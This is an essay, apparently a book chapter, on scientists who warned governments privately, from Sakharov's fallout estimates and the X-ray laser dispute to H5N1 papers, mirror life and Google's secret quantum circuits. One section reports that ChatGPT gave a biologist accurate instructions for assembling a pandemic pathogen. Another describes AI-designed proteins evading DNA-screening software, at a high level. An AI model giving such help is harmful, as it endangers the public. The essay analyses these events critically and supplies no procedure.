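In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet atomic project, asked Sakharov for an article against the American "clean bomb", according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The clean bomb was a hydrogen bomb that would get almost all its energy from fusion and so leave little fallout. Teller had used the prospect of it to turn President Eisenhower against a test ban. That December the Soviet physicist O. I. Leipunskii pointed out that fusion explosions also release neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This radioactive form of carbon remains in the environment for thousands of years and enters living tissue along with ordinary carbon.

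Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated how many people carbon-14 from nuclear explosions would harm. He calculated that the carbon-14 from a one-megaton explosion would give human tissue a total dose of 0.00075 roentgens (an old unit of radiation), spread over all the generations that lived while the carbon decayed. He assumed that the world's population would average 30 billion over that time.

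He then needed the number of illnesses per roentgen. He took it that 2 per cent of births involved a hereditary disease, that natural radiation caused 5 per cent of these diseases, and that people received about 10 roentgens of natural radiation in a lifetime. That works out at one hereditary disease for every 10,000 roentgens (0.02 × 0.05 ÷ 10). He tripled the figure to allow for cancer, weaker immunity and premature ageing. The whole estimate is then one multiplication:

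30 billion people × 0.00075 roentgens × 3 cases per 10,000 roentgens ≈ 6,600 cases per megaton

Sakharov's figure differs from the exact product, 6,750, because he rounded. Radioactive strontium and caesium in the fallout raised the total to about 10,000 cases per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he believed the nuclear powers had tested. Later accounts often describe these cases as deaths, but he counted illnesses too.

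The calculation depends on Sakharov's assumption that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If it is, a thousandth of a roentgen each to 10 million people causes as many illnesses as one roentgen each to 10,000. He reasoned that a single ionisation, in which radiation knocks an electron off an atom, can permanently change a gene. His case was weaker for cancer, where he relied on an analogy with cancer-causing chemicals, whose effects add up, and on leukaemia among radiologists, who had received much larger doses than anyone receives from fallout.

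Defenders of testing replied that cosmic rays gave people a larger dose than the tests did. Sakharov answered that the tests added new victims to those whom natural radiation already harmed. He also argued that the two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and that this did not make war normal. He was most troubled that nobody could prove a test had caused a particular death, so nobody could punish the crime.

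### How the estimate looks now

The physicist von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, compared Sakharov's figures with later ones from the United Nations and the US National Academies. Atmospheric tests totaled about 440 megatons by the last one in 1980. For that total, Sakharov's method gives about 3 million serious illnesses from carbon-14, and the modern figures give 1.3 to 5.2 million. The results agree partly by luck, because Sakharov assumed three times the future population that the UN committee did, but his estimate of the cancer risk was several times too low. His estimate for hereditary disease now looks too high, and researchers have not been able to demonstrate genetic harm from radiation among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also underestimated the amount of testing, since the nuclear powers had already exploded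 about 95 megatons in the atmosphere by the end of 1957.

This comparison doesn't test the assumption of proportional harm, because the modern figures are based on it too. Counting the victims can't test it either because, as von Hippel notes, a few million cases over thousands of years would be undetectable among the far greater number of cancers with other causes.

Regulators call the assumption the linear no-threshold model and still use it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider its reliance on the model, which his order criticised as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. The commission published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The proposal keeps the model but, according to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes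 Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, narrows where it applies. The NRC (2026) also proposed to keep its dose limits but replace a requirement that follows from the model, that operators hold exposure "as low as reasonably achievable".

A regulator can reasonably use the model to set a limit for workers, because a limit that is stricter than necessary does little harm. Sakharov used it to estimate the number of victims, which requires the model to be much more accurate. If very small doses are harmless, most of his 6,600 cases per megaton would not occur.

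### Appeals to Khrushchev

Sakharov published his figures with the government's support. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Sakharov's findings supported that policy, and Khrushchev personally approved a popular version for a magazine aimed at foreign readers, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*. But the United States and Britain wanted to finish their planned tests first, and within months Khrushchev ordered his scientists to prepare to resume testing.

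Sakharov now had to argue in private. In September he took five proposals to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. He wanted the government to hold no tests until at least a year after Khrushchev's March announcement, redesign the planned weapons so that the military could in principle deploy them untested, and drop the rule that every new weapon needed a test. He also proposed investing in computers and developing ways to check a weapon's parts without a full explosion. A presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces the page of his memoirs that lists the proposals. The presentation matches several of them to parts of the later American programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions.

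Kurchatov was ill and needed his doctors' permission to travel, but he flew to Khrushchev's holiday home in the Crimea and presented the proposals. Khrushchev rejected them. Sakharov heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and no longer trusted Kurchatov, who died a year and a half later. In his memoirs, Sakharov conceded that the tests that followed were a great success and technically important, which is evidence against his own case. His proposals would probably have worked eventually, but in 1958 the weapons laboratories would have had to give up useful results.

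The three nuclear powers stopped testing that November. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would resume. Sakharov was the only one who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics. He passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new Soviet tests would give the United States an opportunity to improve its own weapons, and asking whether they would irreparably harm the test-ban talks. At dinner afterwards Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others for half an hour or more. He said Sakharov had "moved beyond science into politics" and told him to leave politics to the specialists.

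Khrushchev had a point, since the note was mainly about diplomacy and American intentions. Sakharov was an authority on what a weapons laboratory could learn from tests, but not on how the American government would respond to them. Sakharov turned out to be partly right. The two countries exploded 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, more than in all previous years combined. But the harm to the talks was not irreparable, because they produced a treaty two years after he wrote the note.

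Sakharov obeyed the order to resume testing and led the work on the largest bomb ever exploded. He halved its power to reduce the harm. By his own formula, the carbon-14 from the remaining 50 megatons would still make about 330,000 people ill.

In September 1962 Sakharov objected to testing two nearly identical warheads built by competing laboratories, one of them his own. He thought testing both would double the number of victims for no military benefit, and he offered to give up his own laboratory's test. After the other laboratory had tested its device, he telephoned Khrushchev to stop the second explosion. The minister in charge, Yefim Slavsky, secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept. He had direct access to the country's leader and a narrow technical argument well within his expertise, but he could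 not stop a minister who wanted the test.

### The partial test ban

The test-ban talks had stalled over how to check for secret underground explosions. In the spring of 1963 Viktor Adamskii, a physicist who worked under Sakharov, suggested banning tests everywhere except underground. Other countries could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water without sending inspectors, and these were also the tests that spread fallout. Adamskii set out the idea in a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get it to the leadership quickly. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed such a ban, and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

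Accounts disagree about how much credit Sakharov deserves. The American Institute of Physics writes that he finally convinced the Soviet leaders to accept an American proposal. Sakharov.space credits the initiative to Adamskii but notes that Eisenhower had suggested starting with atmospheric tests years earlier, and that Khrushchev had not supported him. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii describes an effort by several colleagues at the laboratory. The idea was not new to Khrushchev, but the timing was better because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and protests against fallout continued around the world. The proposal also required less of him than Sakharov's earlier appeals. The weapons laboratories could go on testing underground, and Khrushchev did not have to admit foreign inspectors. Sakharov probably helped the proposal, but it might well have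 succeeded without him.

### Teller and the X-ray laser

Teller had helped to invent the American hydrogen bomb and to found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. By the early 1980s he was promoting the laboratory's X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to produce beams that could destroy missiles in space. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the missile defence research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the X-ray laser, later wrote in a confidential memo, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1988), that a talk between Teller and Reagan was probably a major factor in the decision.

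Teller then described the project's progress in private letters to three officials. He wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, on 22 December 1983, and to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, on 28 December 1984. He mainly promised a weapon, but the same technical claim could support a warning that if an X-ray laser worked, the Soviet Union might build one too and use it against American satellites.

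Woodruff thought Teller's claims were "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He drafted a letter to Keyworth within a week and another to Nitze a month after Teller had written to Nitze. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send the letters, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist who had already heard briefings on the project, would not misread Teller, who was well known as a "technical optimist". He did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments to Nitze, but he objected to the letter's request for money outside the normal budget process and suggested that Woodruff make his case in person.

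Woodruff did so. He met Keyworth briefly in February 1984. A year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, going through Teller's letter in detail, but left no document behind. He did not write to McFarlane because he assumed that Batzel would object again. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed CIA director William Casey, and Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey to respond.

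Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985, citing Teller's and Wood's claims. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory, alleging that Batzel had then retaliated against him. Congressman George Brown saw the correspondence about the grievance and asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate the claims about the laser.

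### What the auditors found

GAO (1986) described the X-ray laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues. It rejected a newspaper report of a design flaw in the measuring instruments, but noted that Livermore's own scientists had questioned some of the data. For GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), auditors compared Teller's and Wood's statements with those of the laboratory's management, including Woodruff, and interviewed scientists who knew the project. The published version replaces the classified dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future". Excalibur was the original X-ray laser design, and Super-Excalibur was a later concept for a much brighter beam.

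| Statement | Woodruff's objection | GAO's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions (Teller to Keyworth) | The agreement was only "solid qualitative" | Weeks later Woodruff himself reported "excellent quantitative agreement" for two of the three |
| The laser was ready for engineering (Teller to Keyworth) | Essential physics experiments remained | Woodruff's successor agreed with him; the scientists interviewed did not agree among themselves |
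| Excalibur's brightness goal was achievable in the foreseeable future (Teller to Nitze) | Not in this century at current funding | Management had given similar dates, assuming money that never came |
| Super-Excalibur might be possible in principle within a few years, with moderate support and considerable luck (Teller to McFarlane) | It was at best a weapon on paper | Management had given no date; most scientists who offered an opinion thought it conceivable or not impossible |
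| One laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet land-based missiles in its view (Teller to Nitze) | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The auditors did not look for similar statements by management; Batzel had told Congress that no data supported it |
| Tests had reached certain levels of energy and efficiency (Wood to Casey) | They had not | Wood relied on results that the laboratory later found to be wrong |

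GAO concluded that Livermore's management, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to, and that the scientists it interviewed did not generally agree on whether the statements were accurate. It confirmed that Batzel had preferred that Woodruff not send his letters. It also found that Woodruff had given his opinions to Keyworth and Nitze, and reported that he said he had no opportunity to give them to McFarlane and Casey.

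These findings weaken part of Woodruff's case. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and other officials, he was as positive about two of the three measurements as Teller was in his letter, though he also said that more experiments were needed to judge whether a weapon was feasible. But GAO used management's statements as its standard and did not try to determine whether either side was right, so it could show only that Teller's claims did not differ much from the laboratory's. Teller may have caused some of that similarity, because Woodruff and his colleagues began to mention Super-Excalibur's much higher brightness goal shortly after Teller's letters of December 1984. At Brown's request, GAO did not examine the grievance.

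The Department of Energy had already commissioned two reports on Woodruff's allegations from George Dacey and John Foster. They concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as those of individual scientists. Foster added that the officials who received the claims, including Keyworth, Nitze and McFarlane, did not feel misled. This is limited evidence, since few officials would want to admit that a famous physicist had fooled them. Foster had also helped found Livermore and later directed it. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his authority, but that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

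In 1989 the congressman Pete Stark called GAO's report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked for a retraction. GAO declined, according to The Scientist (1989). Woodruff was closer to the truth on the most important question, because in December 1984 Super-Excalibur was mostly theory and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. The United States never built a working X-ray laser weapon of either kind.

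### Four scientists write to Deng Xiaoping

Reagan's Star Wars programme also alarmed scientists in China. According to China Daily, the country's response began at a symposium in Hebei province, where participants discussed the programme and the future of Chinese space research. Ren Xinmin, a leading space scientist, said at the symposium that China would fall further behind without its own space station.

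On 3 March 1986 Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun wrote privately to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader. RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) describes all four as veterans of the missile and space programmes. By its account, they warned that decades of focus on military work had crippled civilian science, and that China would be left behind if it did not join a worldwide technological revolution. They asked for an elite programme in fields ranging from biotechnology to space.

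The four men reached Deng by a personal route, bypassing the ministries, each of which might have delayed their proposal or reshaped it to protect its own budget. He wrote on the letter, "Action must be taken on this now." Officials named the programme the 863 Program, after the year and month of the letter. According to an encyclopedia entry, *863 Program*, Deng approved the proposal within two days, and the programme's fund was 10 billion yuan, or 5 per cent of government spending in 1986. The percentage is misleading if the money was meant to last for more than a year, as it probably was, since the programme ran for decades.

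The four scientists' warning was partly about rivals. The United States was indeed spending heavily on new technology, but they could not know from Beijing how much of Star Wars would work. If Woodruff was right about Teller's influence on Reagan, they were responding to a programme shaped partly by Teller's optimism. Their request did not depend on whether Star Wars worked, since China could gain from better computers and biology either way.

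They also had a stake in the decision, because they were asking for money for advanced research and their own field, space, was among those they recommended. But they proposed a much broader programme than their institutes could have run, and they criticised the military emphasis that had shaped their careers. Deng had already given his approval when experts reviewed the proposal and helped to decide which fields the programme would cover, so the reviewers had more influence over how to spend the money than over whether to spend it.

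The *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, credits the four scientists with the proposal and Deng's "strategic vision and resolution" with its adoption. The programme, which ended in 2016, contributed to the Shenzhou spacecraft, the Tianhe supercomputers and the Loongson processors. China might have produced some of these without the programme as its economy grew.

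### Who could correct the letters

Sakharov's estimate of the victims was the easiest of these claims to correct because he had published it. The US government translated the journal, but Sakharov was unknown in the West and nobody there took public notice of the article. A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling published a similar calculation. He expected carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests to cause gross physical or mental defects in 55,000 children, or about 1,800 per megaton. Sakharov's figure was 2,200 cases of hereditary disease per megaton. By contrast, only people inside the weapons programme could judge Sakharov's private argument that the tests were unnecessary, and most of his colleagues did not share his views on testing.

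Deng's experts could examine the Chinese proposal before officials settled the details, and warn him if a field was unpromising or a goal too expensive. They were less able to tell him whether the four scientists had misjudged the Americans, because the best evidence about Star Wars was secret and in the United States.

Teller's letters were the hardest to correct, even though Woodruff, who ran the laser project and was best placed to correct them, had read them. Woodruff wrote letters setting out his objections but never sent them. Keyworth got some of his caution in the January 1984 memorandum and a brief meeting. Woodruff said he had no chance to raise his objections with McFarlane or Casey. Nitze heard them only in conversation, so his files would have held Teller's claim about the Soviet missiles without Woodruff's reply. In 1988 Livermore was preparing a written policy to distinguish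 the laboratory's official views from its scientists' personal ones. Nitze could have learned from such a policy that Teller was writing for himself, but not that Woodruff thought he was wrong.

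## Telling governments before publishing, 2011 to 2026

Teller and the four Chinese scientists wrote to their leaders because they wanted something done. In most cases since 2011, researchers already had a result they wanted to publish, and they told officials or other outsiders first so that publication would do less harm. They usually asked for less than Szilard or Sakharov had, often only for advice or help with a repair. Rosebury and Kabat had done the same with their germ-warfare report in the 1940s, but the war determined when they could publish. The later researchers had to work out for themselves how long to wait, and also how much to leave out.

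### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, two laboratories had papers ready on H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a version that spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the results suggested that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic.

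The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies and could consult a committee about them, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), although neither scientist had set out to warn a government. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board advised the journals in December to remove details from both papers because it feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses. The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

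The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to examine revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision.

NIH (2012) gave the board's official reasons for the change: it had seen clearer manuscripts, heard from more influenza specialists, and considered unpublished epidemiological data and security information. It now thought the results would be directly useful in work on influenza. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka also believed the board had come to better understand the research's public-health value. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication in February.

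The board also had a legal reason to change its advice. CTV News reported that if the journals had withheld details on security grounds, export-control laws would have barred sharing them even with scientists who needed them. One board member said after the March meeting that the board would have preferred to stand by its original advice. If that member was right, the board changed its mind partly because the compromise it had recommended was not available. The six votes against Fouchier's paper also suggest that many members were still worried about security.

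The review was slow, but outsiders could follow it. The board explained its first recommendation in *Science* in January 2012, according to the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013), and it published the result of its March vote. The review's main weakness was that it began after the viruses already existed, so the board could only advise on who should read about them.

American policy now requires scientists to report such work much earlier. The government issued a policy on overseeing dual-use research on 29 March 2012, the day the board met. Under the policy of July 2026, the two flu experiments would probably have counted as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the scientists would have had to stop and report them as soon as they recognised the danger. But that policy does not restrict most computational research, and by 2026 many biologists worried about what people could do with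 computers.

### Test tubes at the White House

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box containing a dozen test tubes to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. A longer extract in the blog post *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) adds that Casagrande told officials tools like ChatGPT could help terrorists choose an agent and obtain the materials.

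Casagrande was acting partly as an intermediary. A *New York Times* article on the MIT Media Lab website almost certainly describes the same demonstration. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who had warned lawmakers about synthetic biology for years, asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen. It gave accurate instructions, and he put the unassembled pieces into test tubes for a colleague to take to the White House.

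The box showed that a chatbot could give a specialist correct instructions and that he could obtain the materials. It did not show that a beginner could have done the same, because Esvelt knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one. It also did not show that ChatGPT had told him anything he could not have found in a library. Nobody assembled the pieces, so the demonstration did not test the laboratory work, where a beginner would probably be most likely to fail.

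Casagrande knew more about the subject than most outsiders. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), he told a Senate forum that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with AI developers since February 2023 to reduce the risk of misuse, including by running controlled experiments. A month earlier, he had told Semafor that the models were "a lot more capable than I thought". But his firm could expect more work if officials and developers took the danger seriously, so those officials and developers had reason to seek a second opinion.

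Two early controlled experiments found that people did little better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. In January 2024 RAND, a research institute, reported no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a chatbot. That month OpenAI reported that in a study of 100 participants, GPT-4 made answers at most slightly more accurate, and this difference was not statistically significant either. These results are evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the box, that chatbots in 2023 had made it possible for anyone to cause a pandemic. They are much weaker evidence about later models, and neither experiment tested whether people could do the laboratory work.

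In his executive order on AI that October, President Biden told officials to set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The briefing may have helped, but the government had first published guidance on such screening in 2010.

### Microsoft repairs the screening software

Someone following a recipe like Esvelt's would probably have to order DNA from a company, many of which use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. A team led by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested whether AI protein-design programs could hide a toxin from this software. They redesigned dangerous proteins, used another program to predict which versions would still fold into a working shape, and sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the software failed to flag hundreds of potentially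 dangerous sequences.

Horvitz's team borrowed its procedure from computer security and kept the flaw confidential while it worked on a repair. Microsoft (2025) says that a small group at a workshop acknowledged the problem, and the team then brought in DNA-synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The team did this discreetly over ten months, according to Microsoft, and published its results in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Officials were probably not the most important people it told, because the software belonged to private developers, who could fix it without waiting for a law or a budget.

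Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the repairs greatly improved detection. News reports gave different figures. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* puts average detection after the upgrades at 72 per cent, while Particle News, which summarises other outlets, says the software still missed about 3 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Both figures can be right if the average includes many sequences that would probably be harmless.

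The 3 per cent figure is the better measure of the remaining danger, but it depends on computer predictions of which proteins would work, because the team made none of them in a laboratory. One of the four developers had not deployed an update. Some DNA companies do not screen orders at all, so better screening software does not limit what their customers can buy.

The team withheld its most sensitive data, including the redesigned sequences. Researchers who want the data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grants different levels of access. NSABB had no such arrangement in 2012, when export-control laws hindered selective sharing of the flu data. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but Tessa Alexanian, who speaks for it in eWeek's report, was an author of the study. IBBIS is independent of Microsoft, but it therefore has a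 stake in the study's success, which could matter if a critic applied for the data.

### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned the whole world at once about an organism that nobody could yet build. Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. According to Common Dreams, the scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people and in many animal and plant species. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala and colleagues, 2024) said that the ability to make such organisms was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments.

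The group came from nine countries and included specialists in immunology, plant disease, ecology and biosecurity, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute. They published a 300-page technical report alongside the article in *Science*. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to make a mirror cell but gave it up in 2023 after studying the risks. Others had also spent years working towards the technology, as two members recall in *Think Global Health*. Like Sakharov, these scientists were arguing against their own line of work, so a wish for funding is a poor explanation for their warning, though the biosecurity specialists in the group had more to gain.

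There is little public evidence that the group briefed governments before publishing. It had good reasons to go public. Nobody had a method a terrorist could copy, and the group wanted laboratories everywhere to stop short of making mirror bacteria, which no single government could ensure. It also had years to hear objections. Its press release, *Policy Forum* (2024), announced plans for meetings to scrutinise the findings, involving the National University of Singapore and other institutions. A statement in JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life until scientists understood the risks better, and for discussion with governments and the public.

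Scientists outside the group had mixed reactions to the warning. One expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science about the dangers of synthesizing* recalled the public backlash against early genetic engineering and did not want it repeated. Another, Marc Güell, thought mirror life might escape the body's main defences. A halt could discourage harmless research on individual mirror molecules, some of which might make useful drugs.

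The biology is uncertain too. A mirror bacterium might starve outside a laboratory, because many natural sugars and amino acids would be in the wrong form for it to eat. Scientists can study parts of the question with mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. But the most direct test would be to make the organism, which the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria want to prevent.

### Google withholds its circuits

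Google's researchers tried to publish a warning about a threat to elliptic curve cryptography while keeping the method secret. This cryptography protects cryptocurrencies and much of the traffic on the internet, and it relies on a calculation that ordinary computers cannot finish in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could do this calculation with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in the 1990s, so anyone planning a defence needs to know how large the computer would have to be.

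In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that a quantum computer would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, to break the keys that protect these currencies, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could break a key about nine minutes after receiving the public part. Nobody has built a machine close to that size, and Google's most advanced processor has 105 qubits, according to Physics World.

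The improvement came from better quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on qubits. Craig Gidney, a co-author, had found them about a year before he described the events in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He had published similar work before, but this time he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", though he does not say from whom. The worry was that some companies might not replace their cryptography in time, and that details of a more efficient attack could help attackers more than defenders. Google eventually decided to publish the size of the circuits but not the circuits.

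Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google's announcement of 31 March, that they had "engaged with the U.S. government" to share the research responsibly. They did not name an agency, give a date or say what either side had asked for. PostQuantum's *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026), a commentary by the consultant Marin Ivezic, describes the contact as a voluntary briefing before publication. These accounts do not show whether officials influenced what Google withheld.

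Saying nothing would also have been risky, because cryptocurrency developers who thought an attack needed a much larger machine might put off a change that will take years. But an alarming estimate without evidence could damage confidence in a currency, and rivals or speculators might spread one for that reason. The authors declared that none of them had bet against cryptocurrencies, and that some owned them, including ones that already use quantum-resistant methods. Nobody had asked the scientists who wrote to Roosevelt or Reagan for such a declaration.

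### Proof without the method

The researchers backed up their figures with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red pen and a green pen that look identical to her colour-blind friend. She wants to prove to him that they differ without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he brings them out, she says whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the pens are different, but he still doesn't know which is red.

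In Google's version, a computer program does the testing:

1. The researchers publish a digital fingerprint of the secret circuit, so that they cannot swap it for another one later.
2. The program uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random test problems, which makes it hard for the researchers to pick easy ones.
3. It runs the circuit on every problem, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
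4. Other software produces a short certificate that the program ran as published and that the circuit passed. Anyone can check the certificate without seeing the circuit.

A circuit that got one problem in a hundred wrong would pass with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10³⁹.

The certificate covers a circuit that performs only one step of the attack, known as point addition, which is less than the headlines suggested. But this step takes the most computation, and specialists can use it to work out the computing resources needed for the whole attack. The estimates of 500,000 qubits and nine minutes also depend on assumptions about how future hardware will perform, which the certificate cannot verify.

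### How long the secret lasted

On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits announced that it had forged a certificate. According to the firm's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), Google's own software accepted the forgery as genuine, even though the circuit it described used no Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive operation that Google's circuits needed millions of. The firm had exploited programming errors, which it could find only because Google had published the code. Google then fixed the errors, and its estimates were unaffected, but for more than two weeks anyone who relied on the certificate had been relying on faulty software. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move the need for trust from scientific experts to software and the people who write it, rather than removing it.

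The circuits stayed secret for about two months. On 1 June Schrottenloher (2026), who works in France, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which described a design that needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney congratulated him and explained that Google's researchers had described the key technique in an earlier paper on a different problem, which Schrottenloher had read and connected to this one. Gidney wrote that the team had never expected the secret to last the year.

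He now thinks that researchers "should just publish openly". Announcing a secret attracts attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies can also learn from a proof whom to threaten. Bischoff (2026) goes further in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, arguing that the secrecy backfired. That may be too harsh, because no computer that existed in those two months could have run the circuits. But the secrecy achieved little, and Schrottenloher's open design gave the public a better check on Google's claim than the certificate had.

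Ivezic expects lawyers and security officials to draw the opposite lesson, that a laboratory should publish nothing. He points out that IBM researchers discovered a powerful codebreaking technique in 1974 and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA) until outsiders rediscovered it in the late 1980s. He also reports that a June 2026 executive order will require some government contractors to report cryptographic vulnerabilities to the government.

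On 2 December, six months after Schrottenloher's paper, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. This disclosure was also private, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). The agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Google had published its estimates and a way to test them, whereas the public had only the agencies' word for the danger and its limits.

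## Private warnings about AI, 2017 to 2026

AI developers had been talking privately to US officials for years before telling them about weaknesses in encryption. One of the earliest reported warnings was about China and included a request for money.

### Altman's claim about China

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos in which OpenAI staff had recorded "alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The article also described Altman's meetings with US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017. He reportedly told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general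 intelligence, is a hypothetical system that could do most tasks at least as well as a person.

When the officials asked Altman how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things," according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). He made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof, but never provided it. Intelligence officials investigated and found no evidence of such a project. One of them told the New Yorker, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

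That quotation is about how Altman used the claim and leaves open where he got it. Futurism's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* goes further and says the official concluded Altman had "made it all up". But he may have repeated a rumour or exaggerated something real. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It covered the whole field and was not a secret crash programme to build AGI, but someone who heard about it second-hand could have mistaken it for one.

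Einstein, Frisch and Peierls had given officials leads to follow in Germany. By this account, Altman offered neither evidence nor a way to find any. But he had taken his claim to people whose job was to know about foreign weapons and technology, so they could check it without relying on his word or his knowledge of AI. Neither Kanchwala nor Futurism reports that OpenAI received any money as a result.

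OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and only later opened a for-profit subsidiary, as Silicon UK recounts, so in 2017 Altman was not asking the government to enrich shareholders. But a research organisation that cannot afford the computers it wants has a strong reason to exaggerate a threat. Some of Yuri Ovchinnikov's colleagues said he had exaggerated one to get money for Soviet biology.

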